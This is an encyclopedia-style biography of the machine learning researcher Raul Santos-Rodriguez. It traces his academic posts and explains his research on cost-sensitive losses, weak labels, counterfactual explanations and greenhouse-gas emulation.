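# Raul Santos-Rodriguez: education, academic career and research

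## Degrees, posts and present roles in the institutional records

Raul Santos-Rodriguez researches machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. He is a professor in the School of Engineering Mathematics and Technology at the University of Bristol in England, and one of two co-directors of the Bristol Digital Futures Institute (BDFI), which combines technical and social research on digital technology. His university staff page, *Professor Raul Santos-Rodriguez*, lists his interests as data science, machine learning and AI, with applications to signal processing in healthcare, remote sensing and music information retrieval (the automatic analysis of recorded music). He received his master's degree and doctorate from Universidad Carlos III de Madrid.

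Much of his work concerns classifiers, which are programs that assign an item, such as a patient record, to one of several classes. A classifier learns from examples that are each labelled with an answer, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Training adjusts the classifier to lower the value of its loss function, the formula that scores its errors.

The staff page gives no employment history, so the order of his posts has to come from thesis records, old staff lists, grant entries and the addresses on his papers. The resulting record has gaps, mostly between 2011 and 2015.

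### Madrid, and the years before the lectureship

Spanish records give his surnames without the hyphen. He defended his doctoral thesis, *Cost-sensitive classification based on Bregman divergences* (Santos Rodríguez, 2011), on 11 July 2011. The thesis is about loss functions for classifiers whose errors are not all equally serious. Jesús Cid-Sueiro supervised it. Antonio Artés Rodríguez presided over a panel of five, with Emilio Parrado Hernández as secretary and Rocío Aláiz Rodríguez, José Luis Rojo Álvarez and Tijl De Bie as the other members. Carlos III's own entry for the thesis gives the year but not the full date, and lists the department as Signal Theory and Communications, on the university's Leganés campus. Bristol lists his master's degree without a date.

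De Bie, the panel's link to Bristol, worked there in the Intelligent Systems Laboratory, the AI research group to which Santos-Rodriguez now belongs. The two men were already writing papers together. *An end-to-end machine learning system for harmonic analysis of music* (Ni, Mcvicar and colleagues, 2011) came out on 25 July, two weeks after the defence. A companion paper by the same four people, *Meta-song evaluation for chord recognition* (Ni, Mcvicar and colleagues, 2011), followed on 2 September. Both papers list three authors at the Bristol laboratory and Santos-Rodriguez at his department at Carlos III.

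Those addresses help date the next step of his career, a postdoctoral post (a fixed-term research job after the doctorate) with De Bie at Bristol. The only detailed account of it is a third-party summary of his personal website, and no Bristol staff record confirms the post or its dates. If the summary is right, the job probably began after the start of September 2011. Even that date is uncertain, because researchers often list on a paper the address of the place where they did the work, even if they have changed employers by the time it appears.

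*Raul Santos-Rodriguez*, a short biography published by Health Data Research UK, a national institute for research on health data, lists earlier positions in industry and at two universities, Valencia and Carlos III. The University of Bristol's *BDFI welcomes two new engineering academics* specifies "the creative technology industry". Neither text gives a company, a job title or a year. Institutions usually write such notes from material that the person supplies, so these are decent evidence that he held the posts, but they don't show when. The industry job may even have come before his doctorate.

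Valencia has slightly better support, since the university keeps a research record under his name. The Universitat de València's *Publications* list has 100 items, but it includes papers from 2023 and 2024, long after he had joined Bristol, so a paper's presence there is weak evidence of who employed him at the time. The list confirms a connection with Valencia but not how long it lasted. We can say with some confidence that he was at Carlos III in the summer of 2011 and on the Bristol faculty by March 2015. The order of the postdoctoral post, the industry job and Valencia remains unsettled.

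### Lecturer, senior lecturer, professor

At British universities, a lecturer holds the first permanent teaching and research grade, roughly equivalent to an American assistant professor. A senior lecturer is one step higher. Some universities also have readers, who rank just below professors and usually earn the title for their research. Only those in the top grade are called professors, and a professorship is also known as a chair.

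The earliest firm evidence of Santos-Rodriguez on the Bristol faculty is a staff entry of 12 March 2015, Tijl De Bie's *Raul Santos-Rodriguez*, which lists him as "Lecturer (Assistant Professor)". He was almost certainly appointed earlier, because De Bie posted his own entry, as "Reader (Associate Professor)", on the Data Science Lab @ Bristol website the same day and was evidently listing people already in post. No public record gives the exact date the lectureship began.

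From 1 August 2016, the University of Bristol lists Santos-Rodriguez as principal investigator, the person who leads a grant and is accountable for it, on an institutional sponsorship award. The award came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main public funder of those subjects in Britain.

He was a senior lecturer by November 2020, when the University of Bristol announced his national research fellowship in *Exceptional Bristol researcher awarded Turing AI Fellowship to deliver world-class AI research*. He was therefore promoted sometime in the five and a half years after De Bie's staff entry. HDR UK's undated biography lists the same rank and is evidently out of date.

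The date of Santos-Rodriguez's promotion to a chair is uncertain. The title "Professor" first appears in the University of Bristol's *Professor Raul Santos-Rodriguez* as it stood on 24 April 2024, an older version of his present staff page. This places the promotion between November 2020 and April 2024. No public notice narrows that range, and it is unclear whether he held another grade in between. During the same period, the university replaced the Department of Engineering Mathematics, where he worked in 2020, with the present School of Engineering Mathematics and Technology.

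### The Turing fellowship and its end date

Santos-Rodriguez's November 2020 award was a five-year Turing AI Acceleration Fellowship, given to fifteen people. EPSRC funded the scheme with £20 million of government money, in partnership with the business department, the Office for AI and the Alan Turing Institute. Some biographies call him a "UKRI" fellow because EPSRC is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for public research funding. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* (2025) states that the fellowships aim to move "high potential mid-career researchers" to a world-leading position by the end of the five years. It lists them as part of a £46 million programme that also has separate awards for researchers already at the top of the field.

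His project is titled *Interactive Annotations in AI*. An annotation is any information that people add to data for a system to learn from, and a label is the simplest kind. The project's aim is to find richer ways for people to teach and correct AI systems. The grant ran from 1 January 2021 to 31 December 2025, with a supplement from October 2021 to the end of March 2022.

In August 2026, eight months after the fellowship's end date, the University of Bristol's *BDFI Operations team* still described him as "a UKRI Turing AI Fellow". This is weak evidence of an extension, because the wording was most likely copied from an older biography. Nearly the same biography, with the same description of his earlier jobs, had appeared in February 2025, when he joined the institute's leadership and the fellowship had ten months left.

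The grant entry is a better guide, though it is also inconsistent. In March 2026, the University of Bristol's *8032 EPSRC Turing AI Fellowship* listed the grant as "Active" but gave the original end date and no extension. If EPSRC had granted more time, the entry would probably have shown a later date. By November 2026 the main grant had disappeared from his staff page. This is consistent with the fellowship ending on schedule but does not prove it, because the university does not always remove finished grants, and the page still lists a small supplement that expired in 2022. The fellowship probably ended when it was due to, so "Turing AI Fellow" is now best read as describing an award he has held.

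### Present posts

Bristol uses two titles for his chair. His staff page listed him as "Professor of Data Science and Intelligent Systems" in both April 2024 and November 2026. BDFI uses "Professor of Data Science and AI and Intelligent Systems" in its announcement of his appointment and its list of directors. The shorter title is safer to cite because it comes from his own page, was the same on both dates, and matches his 2020 senior lectureship, which was also in Data Science and Intelligent Systems.

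In February 2025 BDFI announced Santos-Rodriguez as its new academic co-director from the engineering faculty, filling a post that had been vacant for some months. The University of Bristol had announced on 19 September 2024 that his predecessor, Dimitra Simeonidou, Professor of High-Performance Networks, was stepping down after five years to concentrate on her research projects and other duties. His fellow co-director is Daniel Neyland, a social scientist in the university's business school who has spent more than 20 years on joint projects with computer scientists and engineers. The staff page lists Santos-Rodriguez's half of the job as "Engineering". The institute has its own data centre and an immersive room, the Reality Emulator, in which researchers can walk around visualisations of their digital models.

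He belongs to the Intelligent Systems Laboratory. Bristol.AI's *Research Groups*, an overview of the university's AI research marked "work in progress", also lists him in two narrower groups. The AI and Machine Learning Lab studies questions such as whether a model's probabilities can be trusted and how to explain its decisions. The Machine Learning and Computer Vision group works on images and video.

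The same overview links him to two centres for doctoral training, British programmes in which a university recruits PhD students in yearly cohorts and trains them together. The older is the Centre for Doctoral Training in Interactive AI. Its successor, in Practice-Oriented AI, has funding for a cohort of ten students each year from 2024 to 2028, according to the University of Bristol's *About the Centre*.

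Santos-Rodriguez's exact role in the Interactive AI centre is uncertain. *Research Groups* lists him among ten staff at the centre. In July 2026, the University of Bristol's *Interactive AI CDT Management Team* listed eight of those ten, with Peter Flach as director, but omitted Santos-Rodriguez and Martha Lewis. He may have left the management team, or he may only ever have taught or supervised for the centre. The evidence supports describing him as "associated with" the centre, but not as one of its current managers.

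His staff page listed seven doctoral theses under his supervision in April 2024 and seventeen in November 2026. Their subjects include robot touch, the early detection of dementia and safe reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

### Current grants

Three research grants with fixed dates were running in late 2026.

| Project | Dates | His role |
|---|---|---|
| A Near-Real Time Global Greenhouse Gas Observation and Emissions evaluation System | 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2029 | Principal investigator |
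| Global Methane Flux Inference using Emulated Atmospheric Transport | 1 May 2025 to 31 October 2028 | Principal investigator |
| Transforming the Objective Real-world measUrement of Symptoms (TORUS) | 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2028 | Co-investigator |

The university's records give no end date for the 2016 EPSRC sponsorship, so it may also be formally open, but they don't show what it pays for now.

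The methane project addresses a problem with tracing a gas to its source. Scientists do this by simulating how the wind carried the gas to the instrument that measured it, and these physical simulations are slow. An emulator is a machine learning model trained to give nearly the same answer much faster. The newest grant, which began in October 2026, extends his work on greenhouse gases to a system that would observe them and evaluate emissions worldwide with little delay.

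Ian Craddock leads TORUS, a health project on measuring symptoms objectively in everyday life, and Santos-Rodriguez is one of its eight co-investigators. Santos-Rodriguez also led a smaller environmental project, Self-Learning Digital Twins for Sustainable Land Management, from May 2023 to March 2025. A digital twin is a computer model kept up to date with data from a real object or place. On his staff page, he lists healthcare first among the applications of his work, but both current fixed-term grants that he leads are about the atmosphere.

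## Doctoral research in Madrid on unequal costs of error

Most classifiers learn to make as few mistakes as possible, which is sensible if all mistakes are equally bad. Cost-sensitive classification also considers how bad each mistake is. In his thesis, Santos Rodríguez illustrated it with a lender predicting which credit applicants will default. Lending to a defaulter may lose far more money than turning away a good customer. He thought machine learning researchers mostly ignored such differences because true costs are hard to work out in real applications.

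Santos-Rodriguez wrote his thesis in a signal theory department, but its subject was machine learning theory. Both fields use decision theory. A radar engineer deciding whether a faint echo is an aircraft also weighs false alarms against misses, and can use the same formulas. The loss functions in the thesis work on any data, including bank records.

### Why accuracy matters most near the threshold

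Suppose it costs a lender 5 to accept an applicant who would default, 1 to refuse one who would repay, and nothing to decide correctly. If an applicant will default with probability p, accepting costs 5p on average and refusing costs 1 − p. Accepting is cheaper when 5p < 1 − p, so when p is below 1/6, or about 17%. A lender who treated both mistakes as equally costly would accept anyone with a risk below 50%.

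To apply the rule, the classifier has to estimate a probability for each applicant. Some errors in these estimates are harmless. If the true risk is 60% and the estimate is 80%, the lender refuses either way. But if the true risk is 15% and the estimate is 20%, the lender turns away someone it should accept, although the estimate is off by only five points. Strictly, the estimates need to be accurate only near the threshold of 1/6. Santos Rodríguez looked for loss functions that would make a classifier most accurate there.

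### Bregman divergences

He found them among the Bregman divergences, a family of measures of the gap between two points. Each one comes from a convex function φ, a curve that bends upwards:

D(p, q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − ∇φ(q)·(p − q)

Here p is the true probability, q is the estimate, and ∇φ(q) is the slope of the curve at q. The formula measures how far the curve lies above its tangent at q when both are evaluated at p. This distance is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. For example, if φ(p) = p², the formula gives p² − q² − 2q(p − q), which simplifies to the squared error, (p − q)².

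A lender never observes p, only whether each customer defaulted (y = 1) or repaid (y = 0), so training uses D(y, q). Over many applicants with the same true risk p, the average loss changes with q at the rate φ″(q)(q − p), where φ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. This rate is zero when q = p, so the average loss is still lowest at the true probability for every strictly convex φ. Statisticians call such losses "proper".

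The bend φ″ also determines the penalty for a wrong estimate. For a small error, the divergence is roughly ½φ″(p)(p − q)². Squared error has the same bend everywhere, so it penalizes a five-point error equally at 80% and at 15%. A curve that bends most sharply near 1/6 penalizes errors there more than errors of the same size elsewhere.

Every such loss leads to the true probability if the model is flexible enough to represent it. Hepburn, McConville and colleagues (2018) explain in *Proper Losses for Learning with Example-Dependent Costs* that the choice of φ matters when the model is too simple to do so. Such a model has to be wrong somewhere, and φ determines where. Santos Rodríguez also expected the choice to matter when training examples were unsuitable or little was known about the problem beforehand.

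### The thesis's own family of losses

The family first appeared in a journal article two years before the defence. In it, Santos-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and colleagues (2009), in *Cost-sensitive learning based on bregman divergences*, designed losses for problems with any number of classes. With two classes and the costs of the credit example, the curve is

φₙ(z) = [(5z)ⁿ + (1 − z)ⁿ]^(1/n) − 5z − (1 − z)

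where z is the probability of default and n is a whole number that the designer chooses. The terms 5z and 1 − z are the average costs of accepting and of refusing. As n grows, the bracketed term approaches the larger of the two, so φₙ approaches the smaller one with a minus sign. This is the cost of the best available decision, and it has a corner exactly at 1/6, where the best decision changes. For small n the curve is smoother and less well aimed: its sharpest bend is near 4% when n = 2, and near 16.4% when n = 10. (Hepburn and colleagues print the two costs the other way round, which by their own definition of the threshold would put the corner at 5/6. It looks like a slip.)

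In the limit, the loss is 5 for each defaulter accepted, 1 for each good customer refused and 0 otherwise, so minimising it minimises the lender's actual costs. This first main result applies when the classes overlap, so that no boundary sorts every applicant correctly.

When a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, many boundaries have zero cost, so cost alone doesn't determine which is best. The 2009 article shows that in this case the limiting classifier maximises a margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest training examples. A wide margin leaves room for new cases that differ slightly from the old ones. The article limits this second result to problems where the rule is to pick the most probable class, which treats all mistakes as equally costly. Santos-Rodriguez and Cid-Sueiro (2012), in *Cost-Sensitive Sequences of Bregman Divergences*, later worked out general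 conditions on φ for both results and extended them to unequal costs.

Both results are about increasing n, not collecting more data, and a very large n is hard to use. Training corrects a model in proportion to φ″. At n = 10 in the credit example, φ″ is about 104 at the threshold but about 0.00004 at 50%. A good customer whom the model wrongly rates at 50% therefore has almost no influence on it, and the mistake may never be corrected. Hepburn and colleagues describe n as a "knob" between the true cost and smoother approximations that are easier to train on. The theorems justify the design, but practitioners still have to find a workable n by experiment.

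He also tried the method on medical diagnosis, where missing a disease and raising a false alarm rarely do equal harm. Santos-Rodriguez, Garcia-Garcia and Cid-Sueiro (2009) presented experiments in *Cost-Sensitive Classification Based on Bregman Divergences for Medical Diagnosis* at a conference in Miami Beach that December. In the abstract, they report that results on "various medical datasets" support the method, but they don't name the datasets or give figures.

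### Unlabelled examples and costs that vary

A lender may have thousands of old applications but know the outcomes of only a few of the loans. Semi-supervised learning uses both the records with known outcomes and those without. Santos Rodríguez built on entropy minimisation, which favours confident predictions on unlabelled examples and so moves the decision boundary into regions with few such examples. Ordinary entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is highest at a probability of 1/2. Its counterpart in his family is −φₙ, which for large n is highest near 1/6, so the applicants who count as most uncertain are those for whom the lending decision is close.

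He described the result as the first semi-supervised algorithm to handle both several classes and unequal costs. It assumes that the gaps between classes are larger than the gaps within them. For instance, if good customers fall into two distinct clusters, the method could draw its boundary between them.

The last part of the thesis drops the assumption that a given type of mistake always costs the same. A default on a large loan, for example, costs more than a default on a small one. Santos-Rodriguez gave each example its own loss function, built from that example's costs. Each of these losses is proper, so the true probabilities still minimise their expected sum.

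Hepburn, Santos-Rodriguez, Cid-Sueiro and colleagues developed this idea seven years later. They first tested it on 8,000 artificial points, with a model too simple to fit them. The two mistakes cost 3 and 7, and the costs swapped across a diagonal line, so the right threshold was 30% on one side and 70% on the other. Averaging the costs gives 5 and 5, which erases the difference. As n rose from 2 to 8, the boundaries from individual losses turned towards the ideal ones, while the boundary from averaged costs barely moved. They designed this test to show the method's advantage, so it illustrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of typical gains.

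For a more realistic test, they used a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, 300 of whom should not have received credit. Accepting a bad customer cost the whole loan, Q, and refusing a good one cost the lost interest, Q((1 + i)ᵗ − 1), where i is the interest rate of 5% and t is the number of periods. Under these formulas, the size of the loan doesn't affect the threshold, which is 4.8% for a one-period loan and 17.7% for a four-period loan. Size only affects how heavily each loan counts in training.

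Hepburn and colleagues reported that their method, with a suitable choice of loss, had lower total costs than conventional cost-sensitive methods, both here and in sorting songs by genre. The credit comparison has a problem, though. For the fixed-cost methods they used the dataset's 5-to-1 ratio, but as printed the 5 applies to refusing a good customer. This reverses the usual credit example and doesn't fit their stated aim of compensating for the rarer class, the defaulters. It may be a misprint, but if they ran the experiment that way, the fixed-cost methods were at a disadvantage.

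### From unequal costs to unreliable labels

This work assumes that the labels are right. With Cid-Sueiro, his former supervisor, Santos-Rodriguez later studied which losses still lead to the true probabilities when the labels are weak, meaning incomplete, ambiguous or possibly wrong. Cid-Sueiro (2012), in *Proper losses for learning from partial labels*, had already shown how to convert an ordinary proper loss into one for such data. Cid-Sueiro, García-García and Santos-Rodríguez (2014), in *Consistency of Losses for Learning from Weak Labels*, extended the theory to classifiers that only need to rank the classes or pick the right one. Their poster gives the example of training a program to recognise faces from a photo whose caption names three racing drivers, Alonso, Vettel and Webber. A face in the photo belongs to one of the three, but the caption doesn't show which.

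The addresses on these papers also help fill the gap in his employment record. The December 2012 article lists him at Bristol's Department of Engineering Mathematics, and the 2014 poster by Cid Sueiro and colleagues lists him at Valencia. He therefore most likely held a postdoctoral post at Bristol, then worked at Valencia, then took up the Bristol lectureship.

The method relies on a mixing matrix, M, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each true class. In *Adapting supervised classification algorithms to arbitrary weak label scenarios*, Perelló-Nieto, Santos-Rodríguez and Cid-Sueiro (2017) replace each recorded label with a "virtual label" taken from a matrix that undoes M. Suppose a lender's records are wrong 20% of the time in both directions. A record of "default" then becomes 4/3 for default and −1/3 for repayment, and a record of "repaid" becomes the reverse. Among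 true defaulters, 80% have the first virtual label and 20% the second, so the average is exactly 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The errors cancel out on average, and a standard learning algorithm can use the virtual labels with little change.

With the logarithmic loss that most classifiers use, the negative numbers can let the total loss fall without limit, so that training never settles on an answer. Perelló-Nieto and colleagues avoided this by using squared error instead. Four years later, *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (2021) gave a general condition under which proper losses of this kind have a lower bound.

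Another way to remove the negative value is to add the same amount to every class in the virtual label, which turns 4/3 and −1/3 into 5/3 and 0. The most probable class still gets the highest output, but the outputs are no longer true probabilities. That is acceptable if all mistakes cost the same, but a lender with a threshold of 1/6 still needs the probabilities.

Perelló-Nieto and colleagues tested the method on 31 public datasets, whose labels they corrupted in five ways. When they knew the mixing matrix, virtual labels worked best, and the advantage was clearest at high noise. When they didn't, a version that assumed a general pattern of errors was statistically indistinguishable from using the weak labels unchanged. This is a serious limitation, because the mixing matrix for real annotators isn't known in advance and can't be worked out from weak labels alone. For example, a dataset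 in which someone has swapped two class names throughout looks just like a correct one. The researchers recommend estimating the matrix from a small set of examples with reliable labels.

In *Recycling weak labels for multiclass classification*, Perelló Nieto, Santos Rodriguez and colleagues (2020) studied datasets that mix labels of different quality, such as a few from experts and many from less reliable sources. They treated each source as having its own pattern of errors and looked for the best way to combine the sources, so that adding poor labels would not make the classifier worse than one trained on the good labels alone. Their algorithm used expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden quantities and refitting the model. The article's keywords include cost-sensitive learning, the subject of the thesis.

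Later evidence favours using the mixing matrix M in a "forward" loss, which passes the model's probabilities through M and compares the result with the unaltered recorded labels. In *A Unified View of Forward and Backward Losses*, Bacaicoa-Barber and Cid-Sueiro (2025) found that proper forward losses were consistently more accurate and robust than the alternatives, including the virtual-label approach. The best choice for classifiers that only need to rank or pick classes is still an open question.

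Santos-Rodriguez and his co-authors also considered how weak labels arise. *The Weak Supervision Landscape* (Poyiadzi, Bacaicoa-Barber and colleagues, 2022) sets out nine questions to ask about a dataset, such as whether annotators may skip an example, name several candidate classes or express a degree of belief ("70% confident this image contains a dog"). Others cover whether some classes or examples attract more errors, and whether a label applies to one item or a whole group. A medical record that lists only known illnesses, for example, has reliable positive labels but no negative ones, because a missing diagnosis doesn't prove that the patient is healthy. The questions can help people decide what to ask of annotators when planning a dataset, or work out what the labels mean in one they inherit. The team planned to match each kind of dataset with suitable algorithms and to develop a standard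 way of documenting how people had annotated it.

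## Collaborators and subjects in the publication record

Jesús Cid-Sueiro, who supervised the thesis, wrote nine papers with Santos-Rodriguez between 2009 and 2022, but several people have written more with him. The fullest list of his papers is *Raúl Santos-Rodríguez*, his entry in dblp, a public bibliography of computer science. The counts here use the entry as it stood on 9 December 2025. They treat a preprint, a version posted online before formal publication, and its published version as one paper, but a conference paper and a later journal article with a different title as two.

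| Co-author | Joint papers | Years | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Piechocki | 20 | 2017–2023 | Wireless sensing, locating people indoors |
| Alexander Hepburn | 20 | 2018–2025 | Perception of images and sound, explanations |
| Ryan McConville | 19 | 2017–2023 | Home and wearable sensors |
| Peter Flach | 18 | 2019–2023 | Explanations, activity recognition, diabetes |
| Tijl De Bie | 15 | 2011–2021 | Chord recognition, data projections |
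| Ian Craddock | 11 | 2017–2025 | Home sensors for health |
| Valero Laparra | 11 | 2015–2025 | Perception of images and sound |
| Jesús Malo | 8 | 2019–2025 | Perception of images and sound |
| Matthew Rigby | 2 | 2025 | Greenhouse gases |

The rows overlap, so their counts can't be added up. All eight of Malo's papers also list Laparra, and eight of Laparra's eleven also list Hepburn. The counts also don't show who had the idea, who wrote the code and who only commented on a draft. The order of names is a weak clue. In machine learning, the senior researcher who supervised the work is often listed last, and Santos-Rodriguez is last on many of the recent papers.

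### Music, images and home sensors

De Bie is the earliest of the Bristol collaborators. Seven of their fifteen joint papers are about music, six of them about recognising chords. A chord recogniser is a classifier that names the chord at each moment in a recording. Its labels can be as unreliable as the weak labels that Santos-Rodriguez studied with Cid-Sueiro. Two musicians may write down different chords for the same bar, for example, and no program can match both. One 2011 title mentions "noisy online databases", and a 2013 title mentions the effects of "subjectivity" on measuring accuracy.

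From late 2015, Santos-Rodriguez and De Bie's joint papers were mainly about data projections. A projection reduces many measurements per item to about two, which an analyst can plot. If a plot of hospital patients mainly separates the old from the young, the analyst learns nothing new. The title of a 2016 paper with Bo Kang and Jefrey Lijffijt describes the alternative as "data projections that contrast with prior expectations". De Bie later moved to Ghent, and the joint papers continued until 2021.

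Santos-Rodriguez's first paper with Laparra, of the Valencia group, came out in 2015, a year after the poster that lists him at Valencia. It was about hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph.

Most of the later work with Laparra and Malo is about perceptual distance, a measure meant to score differences between images as people see them. For example, a copy of a photo that is slightly darker all over and a copy with a scrambled face may differ from the original by the same total amount, pixel by pixel, but people notice the scrambled face far more. The group introduced a neural network for measuring perceptual distance, PerceptNet, in 2019, and from 2023 they also applied measures of image quality to sound.

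The first paper with Craddock, from 2017, is on a smart home kit from SPHERE, a Bristol project that used sensors in the home to monitor health. Later titles cover wrist-worn motion sensors, locating people indoors and detecting early-stage dementia from sensor data. Six of the eleven papers also list both Piechocki and McConville, which helps explain why those two are so high in the table. Labels are a difficulty here too, because sensors record continuously but somebody has to note when the resident was cooking or asleep. *When the Ground Truth is not True*, a 2023 paper with Craddock and Flach, is about human biases in such timed annotations.

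### Peter Flach: tools, calibration and explanations

The joint papers with Flach, director of the Interactive AI doctoral centre, begin in 2019, at least four years after the lectureship and eight years after the first papers with De Bie. Joint papers are an imperfect guide to when people met, but Santos-Rodriguez almost certainly first came to Bristol through De Bie rather than Flach. Seven of the eighteen papers with Flach are about explaining or checking the decisions of AI systems.

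Two of the seven describe FAT Forensics, a free Python toolbox. FAT stands for fairness, accountability and transparency. Kacper Sokol is first author of both, and the longer author list includes Hepburn, Rafael Poyiadzi and Matthew Clifford. The toolbox gives developers ready-made code for examining a predictive system, so they don't have to program published methods themselves.

*Classifier calibration*, a 50-page survey from 2023 by Telmo Silva Filho, Flach, Santos-Rodriguez and three others, covers ways to assess and improve the probabilities that classifiers produce. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% chance of being positive turn out positive. Cost-sensitive decisions, like the lender's in the thesis, depend on such probabilities.

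The best documented of the joint papers, *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019), is about counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise. It is also the only one in dblp with both De Bie and Flach. The usual method looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. *FACE* criticises this method because the smallest change may lead to a combination of features that nobody in the data has, where the classifier is least reliable, or may be impractical for the person to make. A mortgage applicant with few skills can't double their salary right away, but might manage it after some training.

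FACE therefore looks for a route through people who already exist in the data. Each past applicant is a point, and the program links two points if they are close enough together. A separate rule removes impossible changes, such as becoming younger. Each remaining link then gets a cost, or weight:

w = f(p̂(midpoint)) × distance

Here p̂ estimates the density of the data around the link's midpoint, and f is a function that falls as density rises. In their first experiment the researchers used f(z) = −log(z). They also give two versions that avoid estimating the density directly. The user then sets how confident the classifier must be in the new decision and how typical the end point must be. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, then finds the path with the lowest total weight to a point that meets both requirements.

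Suppose a rejected applicant and an accepted one are a distance of 2 apart, and the program allows links of that length. Almost nobody is halfway between them, so the density there is 0.01. Using natural logarithms, −log(0.01) is about 4.6, so the direct link has a weight of 2 × 4.6, or about 9.2. Another route goes through two other past applicants in three steps of length 1, with a density of 0.5 at each midpoint. Each step has a weight of about 0.69, for a total of about 2.1. This route is 50% longer than the direct link, but FACE would choose it because its total weight is less than a quarter as large.

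The paper's experiments illustrate the method more than they test it. One used artificial points in two dimensions, and the other turned handwritten zeros into eights through a series of intermediate images. On the artificial data, the outcome depended heavily on the settings. In one version, a maximum link length of 0.25 with two neighbours per point gave no explanation, 0.35 with four gave a good one, and 0.80 with ten gave a bad one. Dense data also doesn't prove that a route is possible, because there may be many people at every stage between two applicants, none of whom ever moved from one stage to the next. Poyiadzi, Sokol and their co-authors left the question of how well the suggestions match real changes to later work.

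### How later researchers have treated FACE

Other researchers had the same problem with settings. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) reports that a short maximum link leaves few or no successful paths, while a long one produces trivial single-step paths. With a limit of 1, the success rate was as low as zero on some tasks, and the researchers settled on 3.

A more practical complaint is about memory. In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*, De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022) used the version of FACE in CARLA, a software library for comparing such methods. This version stores a table with an entry for every pair of records, so memory grows with the square of their number, and 30,000 records need 900 million entries. The researchers therefore gave FACE only 10% of the data. It found a successful change for 15% of rejected people in an income dataset and 24% in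 a credit dataset, compared with 100% and 89% for their own method. These figures are a poor guide to how FACE performs with all the data, because removing 90% of the records also removes most of the intermediate records that its paths pass through.

The method doesn't need the full table. If each point links only to its 50 nearest neighbours, a program can store just those links, about 1.5 million for 30,000 records. Poyiadzi, Sokol and their co-authors had suggested using a sample of the data, which would make the results less accurate.

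Santos-Rodriguez later worked on a version that needs far less data at a time. In *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse*, Small, Clark and colleagues (2023) first search outwards from the person for a nearby point with the desired decision, then build a small graph between the two and find the best path through it. In a trial on intensive care records, the program had access to only 0.28% of the training data at each step. They said they did this for privacy, since FACE needs data from the whole population, but a small graph also avoids the huge table. They also raised a fairness problem. A fixed limit on link length cuts off people in sparse regions of the data, so members of under-represented groups may get no explanation.

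Work from 2025 and 2026 treats FACE partly as a foundation and partly as an older method to beat. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2025), in *FACEGroup*, use its kind of graph to check whether a classifier treats groups fairly. They compare, for instance, how many different explanations men and women need and how large the required changes are. (As printed, their formula multiplies distance by the density itself, as does one option in Small and colleagues. That would make sparse routes cheaper than dense ones, so the original formula is the safer one to use.)

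In *FCx*, Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026) compare their new method with FACE and several others on four datasets. On one of them, drawn from US census records, every change that FACE suggested reversed the decision, but only 4% satisfied the rule that age must not fall, compared with 91% for their own method. FACE can enforce that rule by removing the links that violate it, so they probably ran FACE without the rule. The result reflects the standard software version of FACE more than the original design.

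### Matthew Rigby and greenhouse gases

The two papers with Rigby in dblp, both from 2025, understate the collaboration. The bibliography omits a 2023 workshop paper by Fillola Mayoral, Santos-Rodriguez and Rigby, *Accelerating GHG Emissions Inference*, and the count was made before the main article came out on 5 March 2026. That article, *Enabling fast greenhouse gas emissions inference from satellites with GATES* (Fillola, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), presents an emulator for tracing methane to its sources.

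GATES imitates NAME, a physical simulation from the UK Met Office. For each satellite measurement, NAME releases thousands of virtual particles at the measurement's location and follows them backwards in time for 30 days, recording whenever they come within 40 metres of the ground. The result is a "footprint", a map of how strongly emissions from each place would affect the measurement. One footprint takes about 20 minutes to compute on a single processor core. The study used the GOSAT satellite, and newer instruments make over 100 times as many observations.

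GATES predicts the footprint directly. For each grid cell, it takes 160 inputs, including wind and pressure at several heights, at the time of the measurement and 6 and 12 hours earlier. A neural network transfers these inputs to a mesh of points about 40 km apart. Each point exchanges information with its six neighbours in four rounds, and the network converts the result into a map. Training on 11,165 South American footprints from 2014 and 2015 took 10 hours.

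The trained model takes about one second per footprint, making it roughly 1,000 times faster than NAME. Part of the gain comes from the hardware, because the model runs on a graphics processor and NAME on one ordinary core. A month of about 1,000 footprints takes about 20 minutes instead of 14 core-days. The statistical step that converts footprints into emissions still takes 6 to 10 hours and is now the slowest part.

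To test whether the footprints were good enough, the team estimated Brazil's methane emissions twice, changing only the source of the footprints.

| Period | With NAME (million tonnes a year) | With GATES (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 41.4 ± 4.6 | 42.4 ± 5.0 |
| 2018 | 49.3 ± 6.0 | 52.7 ± 7.0 |
| 2018 without December | 46.5 ± 5.0 | 46.7 ± 5.7 |

December 2018 had fewer than 100 usable observations, and excluding it removes most of that year's gap. The monthly estimates agree less well than the annual ones. Even without December, they differed in 2018 by an average of about 5.5 million tonnes a year, so much of the close annual agreement comes from monthly errors that cancel out.

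Individual footprints are even less accurate. The predicted and simulated areas overlapped by 62% near the measurement, but by only 35% over the full region. GATES tends to blur narrow plumes, which causes the largest errors near big cities, and it does worse around the Andes. It still depends on NAME to account for methane that drifts in from outside the region. The Brazilian test shows that GATES's results match NAME's, but not that either model estimates emissions correctly.

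This article includes a statement of who did what. Elena Fillola carried out the investigation, wrote the software and drafted the text. Santos-Rodriguez developed the idea and the method with Fillola and Rigby, supervised the work with Rigby and helped revise the article. His share of the funding came from the Turing fellowship.

The group has since worked on uncertainty and on other regions. For *Uncertainty assessment in satellite-based greenhouse gas emissions estimates using emulated atmospheric transport* (2025), Jeffrey Clark, Fillola, Santos-Rodriguez and others trained four copies of GATES from different random starting points. Where the copies' predictions differ, the result is less certain. They chose four as the smallest number that would demonstrate the technique.

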